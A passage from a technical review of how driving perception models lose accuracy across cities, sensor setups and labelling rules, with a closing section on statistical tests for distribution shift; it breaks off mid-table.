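Changing the detector's output is simpler but less reliable. When Wang and colleagues added the size differences directly to the predicted boxes, the KITTI detector's bird's-eye AP on Waymo rose to 86.1, but its 3D AP reached only 16.2. The Waymo detector's 3D AP on KITTI fell from 13.1 to 3.9. They explain that the predicted sizes are already slightly closer to the local ones, so adding the full difference overcorrects.

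The correction is also of little use where car sizes are similar. Between Argoverse and Lyft, it lowered 3D AP by about two points in each direction. Wang and colleagues expect a smaller benefit for pedestrians, whose average height varies only from 1.75 to 1.84 m across the datasets, but they didn't test this.

Using ten labelled frames worked better than using the averages on three of the four datasets, by 18 points on Waymo. A few labels can correct several kinds of error at once, including ones the team hasn't thought of.

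### From Singapore to Boston with the same sensors

The five-dataset comparison changes the sensors along with the city. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, avoided this by staying within nuScenes, which used one sensor setup in both of its cities. In their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, they train models on Singapore and test them on Boston. The country still changes, so traffic drives on the other side of the road.

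Both perception models in the benchmark use cameras. StreamPETR draws 3D boxes around objects, and Cross-View Transformer produces a segmented map of the scene from above. The table gives the first of two reported mIoU scores for the map. The two scores differ little.

| Training data | Detection in Boston, mAP | Segmentation in Boston, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore only | 10.18 | 43.47 |
| Singapore, plus imitation Boston images | 13.06 | 50.84 |
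| All of nuScenes | 16.45 | 76.01 |

The Singapore-only models scored 6.3 points lower in detection and 32.5 points lower in segmentation than the models trained on both cities. Relative to the two-city models' scores, the losses are similar, at 38% and 43%.

The standard nuScenes mAP matches predicted objects to real ones by the distance between their centres on the ground, so errors in box size can't explain the loss in detection. The Singapore model must have missed or misplaced more objects, or produced more false detections.

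CityGen, in the middle row, is an image generator that takes the road layout and object positions from labelled Singapore scenes and renders them in the style of unlabelled Boston video. The labels remain valid because only the appearance changes. Training on these images before the real ones closed 46% of the detection gap but only 23% of the segmentation gap. Some of the segmentation gain didn't depend on Boston's appearance, since segmentation still rose to 46.12 when Qian and colleagues gave the generator descriptions of Singapore instead. Much of the remaining loss in segmentation may therefore come from the layout of Boston's streets, which a model can't learn from images based on Singapore's layout.

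However, the gaps probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by changing city. The Singapore models had 12,435 training samples and the models for both cities had 28,130, so part of the difference may reflect the amount of data. More seriously, Qian and colleagues state that the upper baseline was trained on the full nuScenes dataset and that the test covers all Boston scenes. Taken literally, this means the baseline was tested on scenes it had been trained on.

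Cross-city planning results also vary widely between models. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a planned path strayed from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. After moving from Singapore to Boston, the planner SparseDrive had an average error of 1.01 m, which fell to 0.67 m with further training on Boston drives. The same training reduced the error of another planner, VAD, only from 1.16 m to 1.11 m. These planning errors don't measure how many objects either system failed to detect.

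### Why an ordinary test score hides the loss

Developers usually test a model on recordings held out from the same collection they trained it on. Those recordings contain the same kinds of car and road markings, so a model that relies on local peculiarities still scores well. Developers could not have predicted from the KITTI detector's score of 82.5 on KITTI that it would score 11.9 on Waymo.

The test recordings often even show the same streets as the training recordings. NAVSIM, for example, is a benchmark for systems that plan a path directly from sensor data. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the place and recalling the road layout.

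To measure the advantage, they divided the four cities in NAVSIM into separate regions for training and testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner once on the original split and once on the geographic split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set did, however, often include the same street from another drive.

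The results are driving scores out of 100, which combine collisions, near misses, leaving the road and progress along the route. They don't measure detection accuracy. Training on the geographic division lowered the score by 6.1 points for DiffusionDrive, 3.8 for Latent TransFuser and 3.4 for DrivoR. The Ego-MLP baseline, which plans only from the vehicle's own motion, without cameras or LiDAR, lost 1.5 points.

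Comparing published benchmark scores would have hidden most of this loss. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets contain different mixtures of cities and drives.

A street counted as familiar if a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres of the test scene and its heading differed by no more than 15 degrees. DiffusionDrive's advantage from the original training set was 6.9 points on familiar streets and 0.7 on the others, a difference of 6.2. The advantage was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. The table shows the difference between familiar and unfamiliar streets for each city.

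| City | Unfamiliar scenes | DiffusionDrive | Latent TransFuser | DrivoR | Ego-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 739 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Boston | 182 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | −3.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 210 | 13.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 | −1.4 |
| Las Vegas | 41 | −2.0 | 2.2 | 10.4 | −1.5 |

Pittsburgh has the largest inflation for all three planners that use sensors, excluding Las Vegas, which has too few unfamiliar scenes (41) to support a conclusion. DrivoR's 1.2-point inflation in Boston could be chance. The other estimates are also uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive in Pittsburgh runs from 7.9 to 19.3. Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise a street, shows no such inflation in any city.

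The maps that two of the planners draw as they drive are evidence that the problem involves perception. On the same 7,941 scenes, DiffusionDrive's IoU fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for road and from 0.49 to 0.21 for walkways with geographic training. The version with the original training drew road hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible road, with IoUs of 0.65 and 0.66 respectively. DiffusionDrive uses only the current frame, so it can't have seen the hidden road a moment earlier and must have learned much of the layout from training drives through the same place.

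Object detection seems to depend less than mapping on whether the test streets were in the training data. On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues compared SparseDrive under the standard split and a geographic one. Its detection mAP fell from 41.8 to 32.8, while its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3. The two splits have different test sets, so harder scenes may explain part of either drop. Two mapping-only models also lost more than half of their scores.

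These results also cast doubt on the 76.01 mIoU in CityTransfer-Bench. That model was trained in Boston and may have memorized parts of the street layout. If so, even a model trained on plenty of Boston data would score lower in a part of Boston missing from its training data. The benchmark's detection scores also look odd, because 16.45 mAP is far below SparseDrive's score on either split of nuScenes. The test scenes differ, but the accuracy lost by such a weak detector is a poor guide to how much a well-trained one would lose.

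Evidence conflicts on whether driving models rely on remembered streets. In an earlier study cited by Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, found no drop for DrivoR, and concluded that memory of places was unlikely to explain driving performance. That test partly used artificial views, rendered from positions off the recorded path. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on real recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so street recognition can't account for the whole loss. It is still unknown whether street recognition helps at all in rendered views.

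A model's score on streets from its training data overstates how accurate it will be in a new city. The score is relevant for a service that will stay on those streets, at least until their layout changes. A team can check whether its training and test sets share streets using only the positions and headings of its vehicles.

If the source dataset covers several cities, the team can also estimate the loss without buying new labels. It trains one model without data from one of the cities, and another on the same total amount of data, including part of that city. It then tests both on a different part of the city. The result applies only to similar moves. Leaving out Pittsburgh can show how well a model trained in other American cities works in one more, but it would not show the effect of different car sizes in Germany.

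## How much accuracy is lost when sensors or labelling rules change

A new sensor changes a model's input even on streets where the model already works well. But a team can imitate many hardware changes before the new vehicle has driven anywhere. It can delete laser beams or shrink images in recordings it has already labelled, then score the model on the altered copies.

### Fewer or wider-spaced laser beams

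A spinning LiDAR sends out beams at different vertical angles, and each beam traces a ring around the vehicle. The angle between beams matters as much as their number. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei et al., 2022) reports that 64 beams cover 20 degrees vertically in Waymo, while 32 beams cover 40 degrees in nuScenes. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be 27 cm apart at 50 metres in Waymo and 1.09 m apart in nuScenes. At that distance, five or six Waymo beams would hit a car 1.5 m high, compared with one or two nuScenes beams. Each nuScenes beam also returns about half as many points as a Waymo beam.

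To isolate the effect of beam count, Wei and colleagues trained PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, on the original 64-beam KITTI recordings and tested it on KITTI recordings with some beams deleted. The streets, cars and labels stayed the same. The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Test recordings | Bird's-eye AP | 3D AP | 3D AP of adapted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
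| 32 beams | 79.8 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points in each | 73.6 | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 64.9 | 47.5 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 56.3 | 38.8 | 55.2 |

Going from 32 lidar beams to 16 lowered 3D AP by 18.4 points. The first halving, from 64 beams to 32, seems to do less damage. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey that thinned KITTI in the same way, found that six detectors kept reasonable accuracy at 32 beams, while every detector dropped clearly at 16.

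The adapted detector in the last column was trained on thinned copies of the labelled KITTI recordings while learning to imitate a detector that used more beams. At 32 beams, training on thinned copies without the imitation raised 3D AP only from 65.9 to 67.0. Training a detector for the sparser sensor would therefore have helped little, and any remaining loss at 32 beams comes from the missing points themselves. At 16 beams, the adapted detector scored 12.4 points higher than the unadapted one, so retraining was clearly worthwhile.

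Reducing the number of lidar beams lowers accuracy most at long range. *Segment, Lift and Fit* (2024) tested an automatic labelling method, rather than a trained detector, with 64 beams and with 8. With 8 beams, the method's AP was 13 points lower on easy cars and 28 points lower on moderate ones, which are usually farther away.

Sparse beams also seem to make a detector's boxes fit cars less accurately before they make it miss cars. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside LiDARs with 16 to 128 beams. For cars within 20 metres, the number of beams that effectively cover the car ranged from 4.5 to 67.5. Over that range, the fitted trend implies a gain in average IoU of 11.2 percentage points for one detector and 17.6 for another, but the share of cars found had no significant relation to the number of beams. Because the sensors stood beside the road, the figures may not apply to sensors on a moving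 vehicle.

Wei and colleagues identify point density as the key factor in moving a detector between datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues identify car size. Their evidence comes from different moves. Wei and colleagues went from Waymo to nuScenes, which changes the beam spacing a great deal and involves no German cars. Combining density matching with imitation raised a detector's 3D AP on nuScenes from 17.2 to 22.9, while correcting for car size raised it only to 18.6. Even 22.9 is a poor score, so density can't be the whole explanation. The adaptation also lowered AP on Waymo itself from 54.0 to 40.0.

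Comparisons between whole datasets can't isolate the accuracy lost to a change in sensors or labelling rules, because several things change at once. *AutoExpert* (2025) attributes the poor performance on nuScenes of a detector trained on Argoverse 2 to differences in the LiDARs' range, field of view, density, sensitivity and scanning frequency. But the datasets were also recorded in different places, and Argoverse 2 labels 30 classes of object while nuScenes labels 10. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) found that results in LiDAR segmentation depended strongly on which pair of datasets it used, so a team can't apply a loss measured on one pair to another.

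### A new LiDAR layout in the same region

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares data from two vehicles, keeping the region and the labelling rules the same. Both vehicles recorded urban and suburban roads in Japan. RoboTaxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. RoboBus is so tall and boxy that a single roof LiDAR would leave blind spots low down at the sides and rear. It therefore has 40-beam and 64-beam units at the front, rear and front corners. The comparison changes both the position and the type of LiDAR.

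They tested the same detector design on RoboBus after training it on different data. The scores use nuScenes's mAP.

| Training data | mAP | Cars | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTaxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| RoboTaxi, then 10% of RoboBus | 61.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| RoboTaxi, then all of RoboBus | 64.6 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 63.9 |

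A detector trained only on RoboBus scored 62.0, so the gap to a local model was 8.9 points. This is much smaller than the 73-point gap between the KITTI detector and the local one on Waymo, though the two gaps are measured with different scores.

Buses account for 10.0 of the 11.4 points lost between the first and last rows. AP for cars fell by 3 points, and AP for pedestrians did not fall. Some of the loss on buses may be unrelated to the sensors, because the RoboTaxi recordings probably contained too few buses to learn from. When Tanaka and colleagues added RoboBus recordings to the training data, AP for buses also rose on RoboTaxi's own test set, from 49.7 to 66.4.

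The first 10% of the labels, at most 1,300 frames, recovered nearly the whole gap. Training on unlabelled recordings instead lowered accuracy in two studies. Tanaka and colleagues used a larger model to predict the RoboBus labels and trained the detector on those predictions, which lowered mAP from 53.1 to 52.0 and the pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6. In Wei and colleagues' 32-beam test, a method that retrains a detector on its own predictions lowered 3D AP from 65.9 to 57.6. A team that adapts a model in this way needs some target labels to check whether the model has got worse.

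### Focal length and resolution

A single camera image contains no direct measurement of distance. A monocular detector, which works from one image, has to infer distance from how large an object looks. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry-based Distance Decomposition for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, write the relation as

Z = f·H / h,

where Z is the distance, H the object's real height in metres, h its height in the image in pixels and f the camera's focal length, also in pixels.

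Suppose a model learned this relation with a focal length f, and the team fits a lens with focal length k·f without updating the model. A car at distance Z now appears h = k·f·H/Z pixels high. The model still converts pixels to metres with the old f, so its estimate is

Ẑ = f·H / h = Z / k.

If the focal length changes by a factor of k, the relative error in estimated distance is 1/k − 1 at every distance. With a focal length 20% longer, the model's estimates are 17% too short, so a car 60 metres away is estimated to be at 50 metres. With one 20% shorter, they are 25% too long, and the same car is estimated to be at 75 metres. Overestimates are more dangerous because the vehicle may brake too late.

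Changing the resolution has the same effect, because f is measured in pixels. If a team halves the width and height of its images to save computing time, k is 0.5 and objects seem twice as far away. Cropping an image leaves f unchanged.

Shi and colleagues trained their detector, MonoRCNN, on KITTI and tested it on nuScenes, along with an earlier detector, M3D-RPN. The table gives each detector's mean distance error, in metres, for the cars it found.

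| Detector and test set | All distances | 20–40 m | Over 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRCNN on KITTI | 1.14 | 1.27 | 2.59 |
| MonoRCNN on nuScenes | 2.39 | 2.84 | 8.65 |
| M3D-RPN on KITTI | 1.26 | 1.33 | 2.73 |
| M3D-RPN on nuScenes | 2.75 | 3.29 | 10.73 |

At 30 metres, the middle of the 20–40 metre band, failing to correct for a focal length that is 20% longer would produce an error of 5 metres, and failing to correct for one that is 20% shorter would produce an error of 7.5 metres. Both detectors had smaller errors than these on nuScenes. MonoRCNN takes the camera's focal length as an input, so an uncorrected focal length can't explain why its error doubled. Shi and colleagues present the result as evidence that MonoRCNN generalises to other cameras. It does generalise better than M3D-RPN, but its average error of 8.65 metres beyond 40 metres is still large.

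The formula suggests where the rest of the error may come from. One source is H, because a detector that expects the average KITTI height of 1.53 m will place a car of the average Waymo height, 1.79 m, about 15% too near. The other is h. A small error Δh in the height in pixels shifts the distance by about

ΔZ ≈ Z²·Δh / (f·H),

which grows with the square of the distance. For a car 1.5 m high and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by 0.27 metres at 20 metres and by 2.4 metres at 60. Shi and colleagues found that their detector's uncertainty about h rose sharply for distant cars. A camera with finer pixels and the same lens raises f and so reduces this error, provided that the team retrains the model or corrects for the new f.

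### Mounting position and radar settings

Some detectors also estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. On a flat road, a camera at height c sees a point at distance Z at an angle θ below the horizon, where tan θ = c/Z. For a camera 1.5 metres up and a car 30 metres away, θ is 2.9 degrees. If the camera tilts by one degree and the model still assumes the old angle, it will estimate the car's distance as 22 or 46 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. If the team raises the camera to 2 metres without correcting for it, the estimate will be 22.5 metres. A model that relies on this cue alone would make these errors. A real network combines several cues, so the team should measure the effect by re-rendering or re-recording a few scenes from the new position.

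Changing a radar's bandwidth changes the input to a perception model. An automotive radar sweeps across a band of frequencies, and the smallest difference in distance it can resolve is c/(2B), where B is the width of the band and c here is the speed of light. This is 50 cm with 300 MHz of bandwidth and 15 cm with 1 GHz. A car 4 metres long therefore spans 8 distance steps at the lower bandwidth and about 27 at the higher, and a network trained at one bandwidth may not recognise cars at the other.

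The time between a radar's sweeps limits the speeds it can measure without ambiguity. For a 77 GHz radar that sweeps every 50 microseconds, the limit is 19.5 metres per second in either direction. Unless the radar resolves the ambiguity another way, a car approaching at 25 metres per second will appear to be moving away at 14. This error follows from the physics of the sensor, but a team can't calculate from it how many points of AP its model will lose.

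### When the labels follow different rules

A score can also fall because the target labels follow different rules, even when the detector works as well as before. Suppose the source annotators draw a car's box around its body, which is 1.8 m wide, and the target annotators include the mirrors, which makes the box 2.1 m wide. A predicted box that matches the body's width and height but is a fifth too short in length has an IoU of 0.80 under the source rule and 0.69 under the target rule, so it fails the target evaluation at a threshold of 0.7. The difference can be larger for people half hidden behind parked cars. If one set of annotators draws the whole person and the other draws only the visible half, a box that is perfect under one rule has an IoU of 0.5 under the other.

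When labelling rules set a minimum object size, correct detections of smaller objects count as false positives unless the benchmark marks those objects to be ignored. Suppose a detector finds ten labelled cars and five distant ones that the target annotators left out as too small. A third of its boxes then count as false. The effect on AP depends on the detector's confidence scores. If all five small cars score lower than the other ten, AP does not change, because it averages precision only at the boxes counted as correct, and the false ones all rank below them.

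Several results suggest that differences in labelling rules cause much of the accuracy loss when LiDAR detectors are used on new datasets. *UniFlow* (2025) trained models to estimate how each laser point moves between two scans, a task that needs no object classes. Training on several datasets with different LiDARs consistently improved accuracy, and differences in point density did little harm. *UniFlow* suggests that detection benefits less from combining datasets because they define their classes differently.

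Tanaka and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they pooled recordings from RoboTaxi and RoboBus, which share the same labelling rules, mAP rose from 58.6 to 63.3 on RoboTaxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on RoboBus. They contrast this with an earlier method, MDT3D, which pooled public datasets with different rules and scored below the single-dataset detectors on all four datasets, falling from 40.2 to 6.4 on Waymo. The public datasets also differ in country and car size, so labelling rules are only one possible reason for the lower scores.

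In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mismatched class names from other causes of accuracy loss in camera detection. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on Cityscapes, on BDD100K and on two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365, then tested each version on all four. They scored the results in two ways. Shared-label scoring counts only classes whose names occur in both datasets. Open-label scoring renames each prediction to the target class with the most similar name if CLIP, a model that links text and images, rates the similarity at 0.6 or more, and leaves the boxes unchanged. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

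| Trained on → tested on | Shared-label | Open-label | Local model | Gap after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K → Cityscapes | 27.5 | 28.7 | 40.2 | 11.5 |
| COCO → Cityscapes | 20.6 | 23.5 | 40.2 | 16.7 |
| Objects365 → Cityscapes | 26.8 | 29.6 | 40.2 | 10.6 |
| Cityscapes → BDD100K | 2.5 | 4.0 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| COCO → BDD100K | 13.1 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 13.8 |
| Objects365 → BDD100K | 10.3 | 13.2 | 29.8 | 16.6 |

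Renaming recovered between 1.2 and 2.9 points and left gaps of 10.6 to 25.8 points. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that changes in appearance, viewpoint and context dominate in the hardest cases. Their test does not support a conclusion that strong, because open-label scoring does not change the boxes. If two datasets draw boxes differently or omit different small objects, the full effect of those differences remains in the last column.

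The paper is also inconsistent in two places. The table above follows the headings in the paper's results, but the discussion swaps the training and test datasets, making 27.5 the Cityscapes detector's score on BDD100K. The headings are more plausible, since Cityscapes is smaller and has no night scenes, and they match the abstract. For the move from Objects365 to BDD100K, a check of the similarity threshold gives an open-label score of 58.0, but the main results give 13.2, and even the detector trained on BDD100K scored only 29.8. These inconsistencies make the small gain from renaming weak evidence that class names matter little.

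A team can measure the effect of its own labelling rules more directly by relabelling a few hundred source images under the target rules and scoring the existing model against both sets of labels. The images and the model are the same, so any difference in score comes from the rules.

### Waymo's change of vehicle

In 2026 Waymo began carrying passengers in the Ojai, a van that changes most of these things at once. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* lists 13 cameras, five LiDARs and six radars, compared with 29 cameras on the earlier Jaguar I-Pace. Sources disagree on the number of LiDARs. Waymo's *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (2024) and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* both give four. The Next Web also reports 42% fewer sensors overall, which fits four LiDARs if the Jaguar had five LiDARs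 and six radars, as 9to5Google reports.

The remaining sensors are different too. *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (Waymo, 2026) describes new 17-megapixel cameras, LiDARs that illuminate the scene and process data differently, and new radar algorithms. A monocular detector would need to be corrected for the new cameras. Waymo's system also measures distance with LiDAR and radar, so it should depend less than a monocular detector on the apparent size of objects.

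Waymo has published only a general description of how it revalidates its system on new hardware. In 2024 it said it tests new hardware, from single components to the whole system, with structured tests, real-world driving and simulation. By then the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. In February 2026 it said it had validated the system through its safety framework, and that it reconfigures the sensors and generalises its AI for each type of vehicle. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) adds that employees had ridden in the driverless Ojai for months before the first members of the public. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the van was open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles by 19 August.

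Waymo's announcements give no detection scores for the old model on the new sensors, or for the new model on either set, so they can't show how much accuracy would have been lost without retraining. Waymo claims that experience from earlier hardware drastically reduces the miles it needs to train and validate a new generation. Tanaka and colleagues' results make the claim about training plausible, since a detector first trained on RoboTaxi data needed only a tenth of the RoboBus labels to come within 0.2 points of one trained from scratch on all of them. Tanaka and colleagues did not test whether old recordings can also replace part of the validation.

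## Testing whether two sets of recordings differ

Published results show which changes tend to harm perception models, but not whether a team's own target recordings contain them. A two-sample test compares two samples and returns a p-value, the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. Teams usually report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, which produces a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed.

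For driving data the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the source recordings to compare with, called the reference set.
2. Convert every frame into a short list of numbers, either an embedding (a numerical summary computed by a neural network) or the perception model's own outputs.
3. Pick a statistic that measures how far apart two sets of such lists are.
4. Compute the statistic between groups of held-out source drives, to learn how large it gets when nothing has changed.
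5. Compute it between the reference set and the target set, and compare the result with step 4.

### The reference set and the numbers to compare

The reference set should contain source drives that the perception model was not trained on. A model is usually more confident on its training images than on new ones, so a test on its outputs could detect a difference between the training set and new recordings even if both come from the same streets. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks on one set of images and running the tests on others.

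The choice of reference data also depends on what the team wants to know. If it recorded the target city only in the daytime in June and compares those recordings with a full year of source data, the test will detect differences in season and time of day as well as city. Comparing them with June daytime recordings from the source set isolates the effect of the city better. The full source set is the right reference if the team wants to know whether the target differs from everything the model has learned from.

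Raw pixels are a poor basis for the test. A two-megapixel colour image contains about six million numbers, and moving the camera by a metre changes most of them. An embedding reduces the image to perhaps a few hundred numbers. The team can take it from a vision foundation model, which captures general appearance, or from an inner layer of the perception model, which captures what that model responds to. Either way, different images can have the same embedding, and no test on the embeddings can then distinguish them. Rabanser and colleagues expect this to be rare unless someone deliberately causes it. Small objects are a more likely problem in driving, because a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that they may barely affect the embedding of the whole image.

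### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar frames are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. For m source embeddings x and n target embeddings y, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, estimate its square as

MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two embeddings are. Rabanser and colleagues used exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled data. If both sets come from one distribution, a frame is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and the three terms cancel. Gretton and colleagues prove that the true MMD with a kernel of this shape is zero only when the distributions are identical.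 Simpler kernels can miss differences, such as a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the source frames are at 0 and 1, the target frames are at 2 and 3, and σ is 2. The similarity between the two source frames is 0.607, as is the similarity between the two target frames. The average similarity between a source frame and a target frame is 0.222, so MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or 0.77.

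To judge whether 0.77 is large, the team pools the frames, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the estimate. Four frames can be split into two pairs in only two other ways, which give −0.12 and −0.64. The estimate can be negative even though the true value can't. The observed value is the largest of the three, but the p-value is still 1/3 because there are only three possible arrangements.

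Larger samples have far too many arrangements to try, so the team tries a random selection of B of them. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which uses MMD to compare bacterial samples, gives the usual formula:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B).

With 60 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/61, or 0.016, however different the sets are.

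MMD can also show where two sets differ. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which is an embedding's average similarity to the source frames minus its average similarity to the target frames. It is most negative where target frames are common and source frames are rare. A team can sort the target frames by this value and look at the lowest few dozen.

The calculation covers every pair of frames, about 800 million pairs for 20,000 source and 20,000 target frames, and each shuffle requires adding up the values for all the pairs again. A faster version of MMD uses only a small fraction of the pairs, but it misses more real differences. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the full version detected the difference between photographs of two groups of facial expressions in every run, while the fast version detected it in 58% of runs. *A Permutation-free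 Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that it needs no shuffling. This makes the test hundreds of times faster but, according to the paper, reduces its power, the probability of detecting a real difference, by a factor of about √2.

### Training a classifier to tell source from target

A classifier two-sample test replaces the fixed kernel with a trained model. In the procedure Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe, the team labels source examples 0 and an equal number of target examples 1, shuffles them, and splits them into training and test sets. The team then trains a classifier to predict the label, measures its accuracy on the test set, and calculates how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

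If the two sets come from the same distribution, any classifier trained to tell them apart has an expected accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy on n independent test examples is roughly normal, with variance 1/(4n). For 1,000 examples the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the significance level is α, the power is

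Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the 5% level, detecting a difference that allows 65% accuracy with a probability of 80% takes about 70 independent test examples. A difference that allows only 53% takes about 1,700.

The team has to split its data between training the classifier and testing it, and a small dataset is too small for either a good classifier or a precise test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) names this as one weakness of the method. Another is that accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so a target frame counts the same whether the classifier gives it a 51% or a 99% probability of being from the target. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) builds the test on the probabilities instead, which preserves this difference.

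The classifier gives the team an interpretable number, the share of frames it assigns to the right set, and a ranking of the frames that look most typical of the target. With driving data, the team should look at those frames before interpreting the accuracy. A reflection on the windscreen or a visible strip of bonnet might be enough to tell two vehicles' recordings apart perfectly, even if it has little to do with the new city.

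### Tests on the model's own outputs

The perception model already reduces each image to a few numbers, so a team can compare its outputs on the two sets without computing an embedding. Lipton and colleagues showed that label shift, a change in class frequencies alone, always changes the distribution of a classifier's outputs if its confusion matrix is invertible. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this comparison also works when the images themselves change.

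They compared each class probability separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each class, the test finds the largest difference, across all values z, between the share of source images with a probability below z and the share of target images with a probability below z. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, at least one p-value would have to fall below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to indicate a shift.

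Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift in two collections of tiny images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). The shifts included noise, rotation and the removal of some images of one class, and most affected 10%, 50% or all of the target images. The table gives the percentage of shifts each method detected for each number of target images.

| Numbers compared and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
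|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Embedding from an untrained network, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Embedding from an untrained network, KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Source-or-target classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Model's predicted classes only, chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |

The model's class probabilities worked best overall. With 1,000 images, they detected 70% of shifts, while the predicted class alone detected 46%. The source-or-target classifier was nearly useless with ten or twenty images but did much better with thousands. Testing each dimension separately worked about as well as MMD despite the severe correction, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues.

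Even the best method needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small shifts, a rate it reached with 20 images for large ones. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, this method detected the change in 7% of cases with 200 images and in 70% with 10,000. A modest rise in the share of motorcycles could therefore go undetected in a test on a few hundred frames.

The ranking may not carry over to driving, because an image classifier gives one set of probabilities per image, whereas a detector gives a variable number of boxes. A team could summarise each frame by the number of boxes in each class, their average confidence and their average size, but Rabanser and colleagues didn't test summaries of this kind. A change in these summaries would also be ambiguous, since a detector that reports fewer pedestrians in the target city may be missing them, or fewer people may walk there.

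In the study, the method also detected a shift that did not harm the classifier. The shift was between MNIST's own training and test images, which researchers generally treat as a random split. The sixes differed slightly in slant and shape, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method could probably also detect a shift between two ordinary weeks of driving in one city.

### Frames from one drive are not independent

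The formulas above assume independent examples, but consecutive video frames aren't independent because frames from one drive share the weather, the light, the vehicle and often the street. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated time steps as an open problem, but survey statisticians have long had a correction for samples that come in clusters, such as several people from each household.

Let ρ be the correlation between two frames of the same drive in some measured quantity, say brightness. If every drive supplies m frames, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor of

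1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. For 50 drives of 400 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.5 = 200.5. The 20,000 frames then carry about as much information on the mean as 20,000/200.5, or 100, independent frames. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of collecting data, with the same correlation.

| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Design effect | Equivalent independent frames |
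|---|---|---|---|---|
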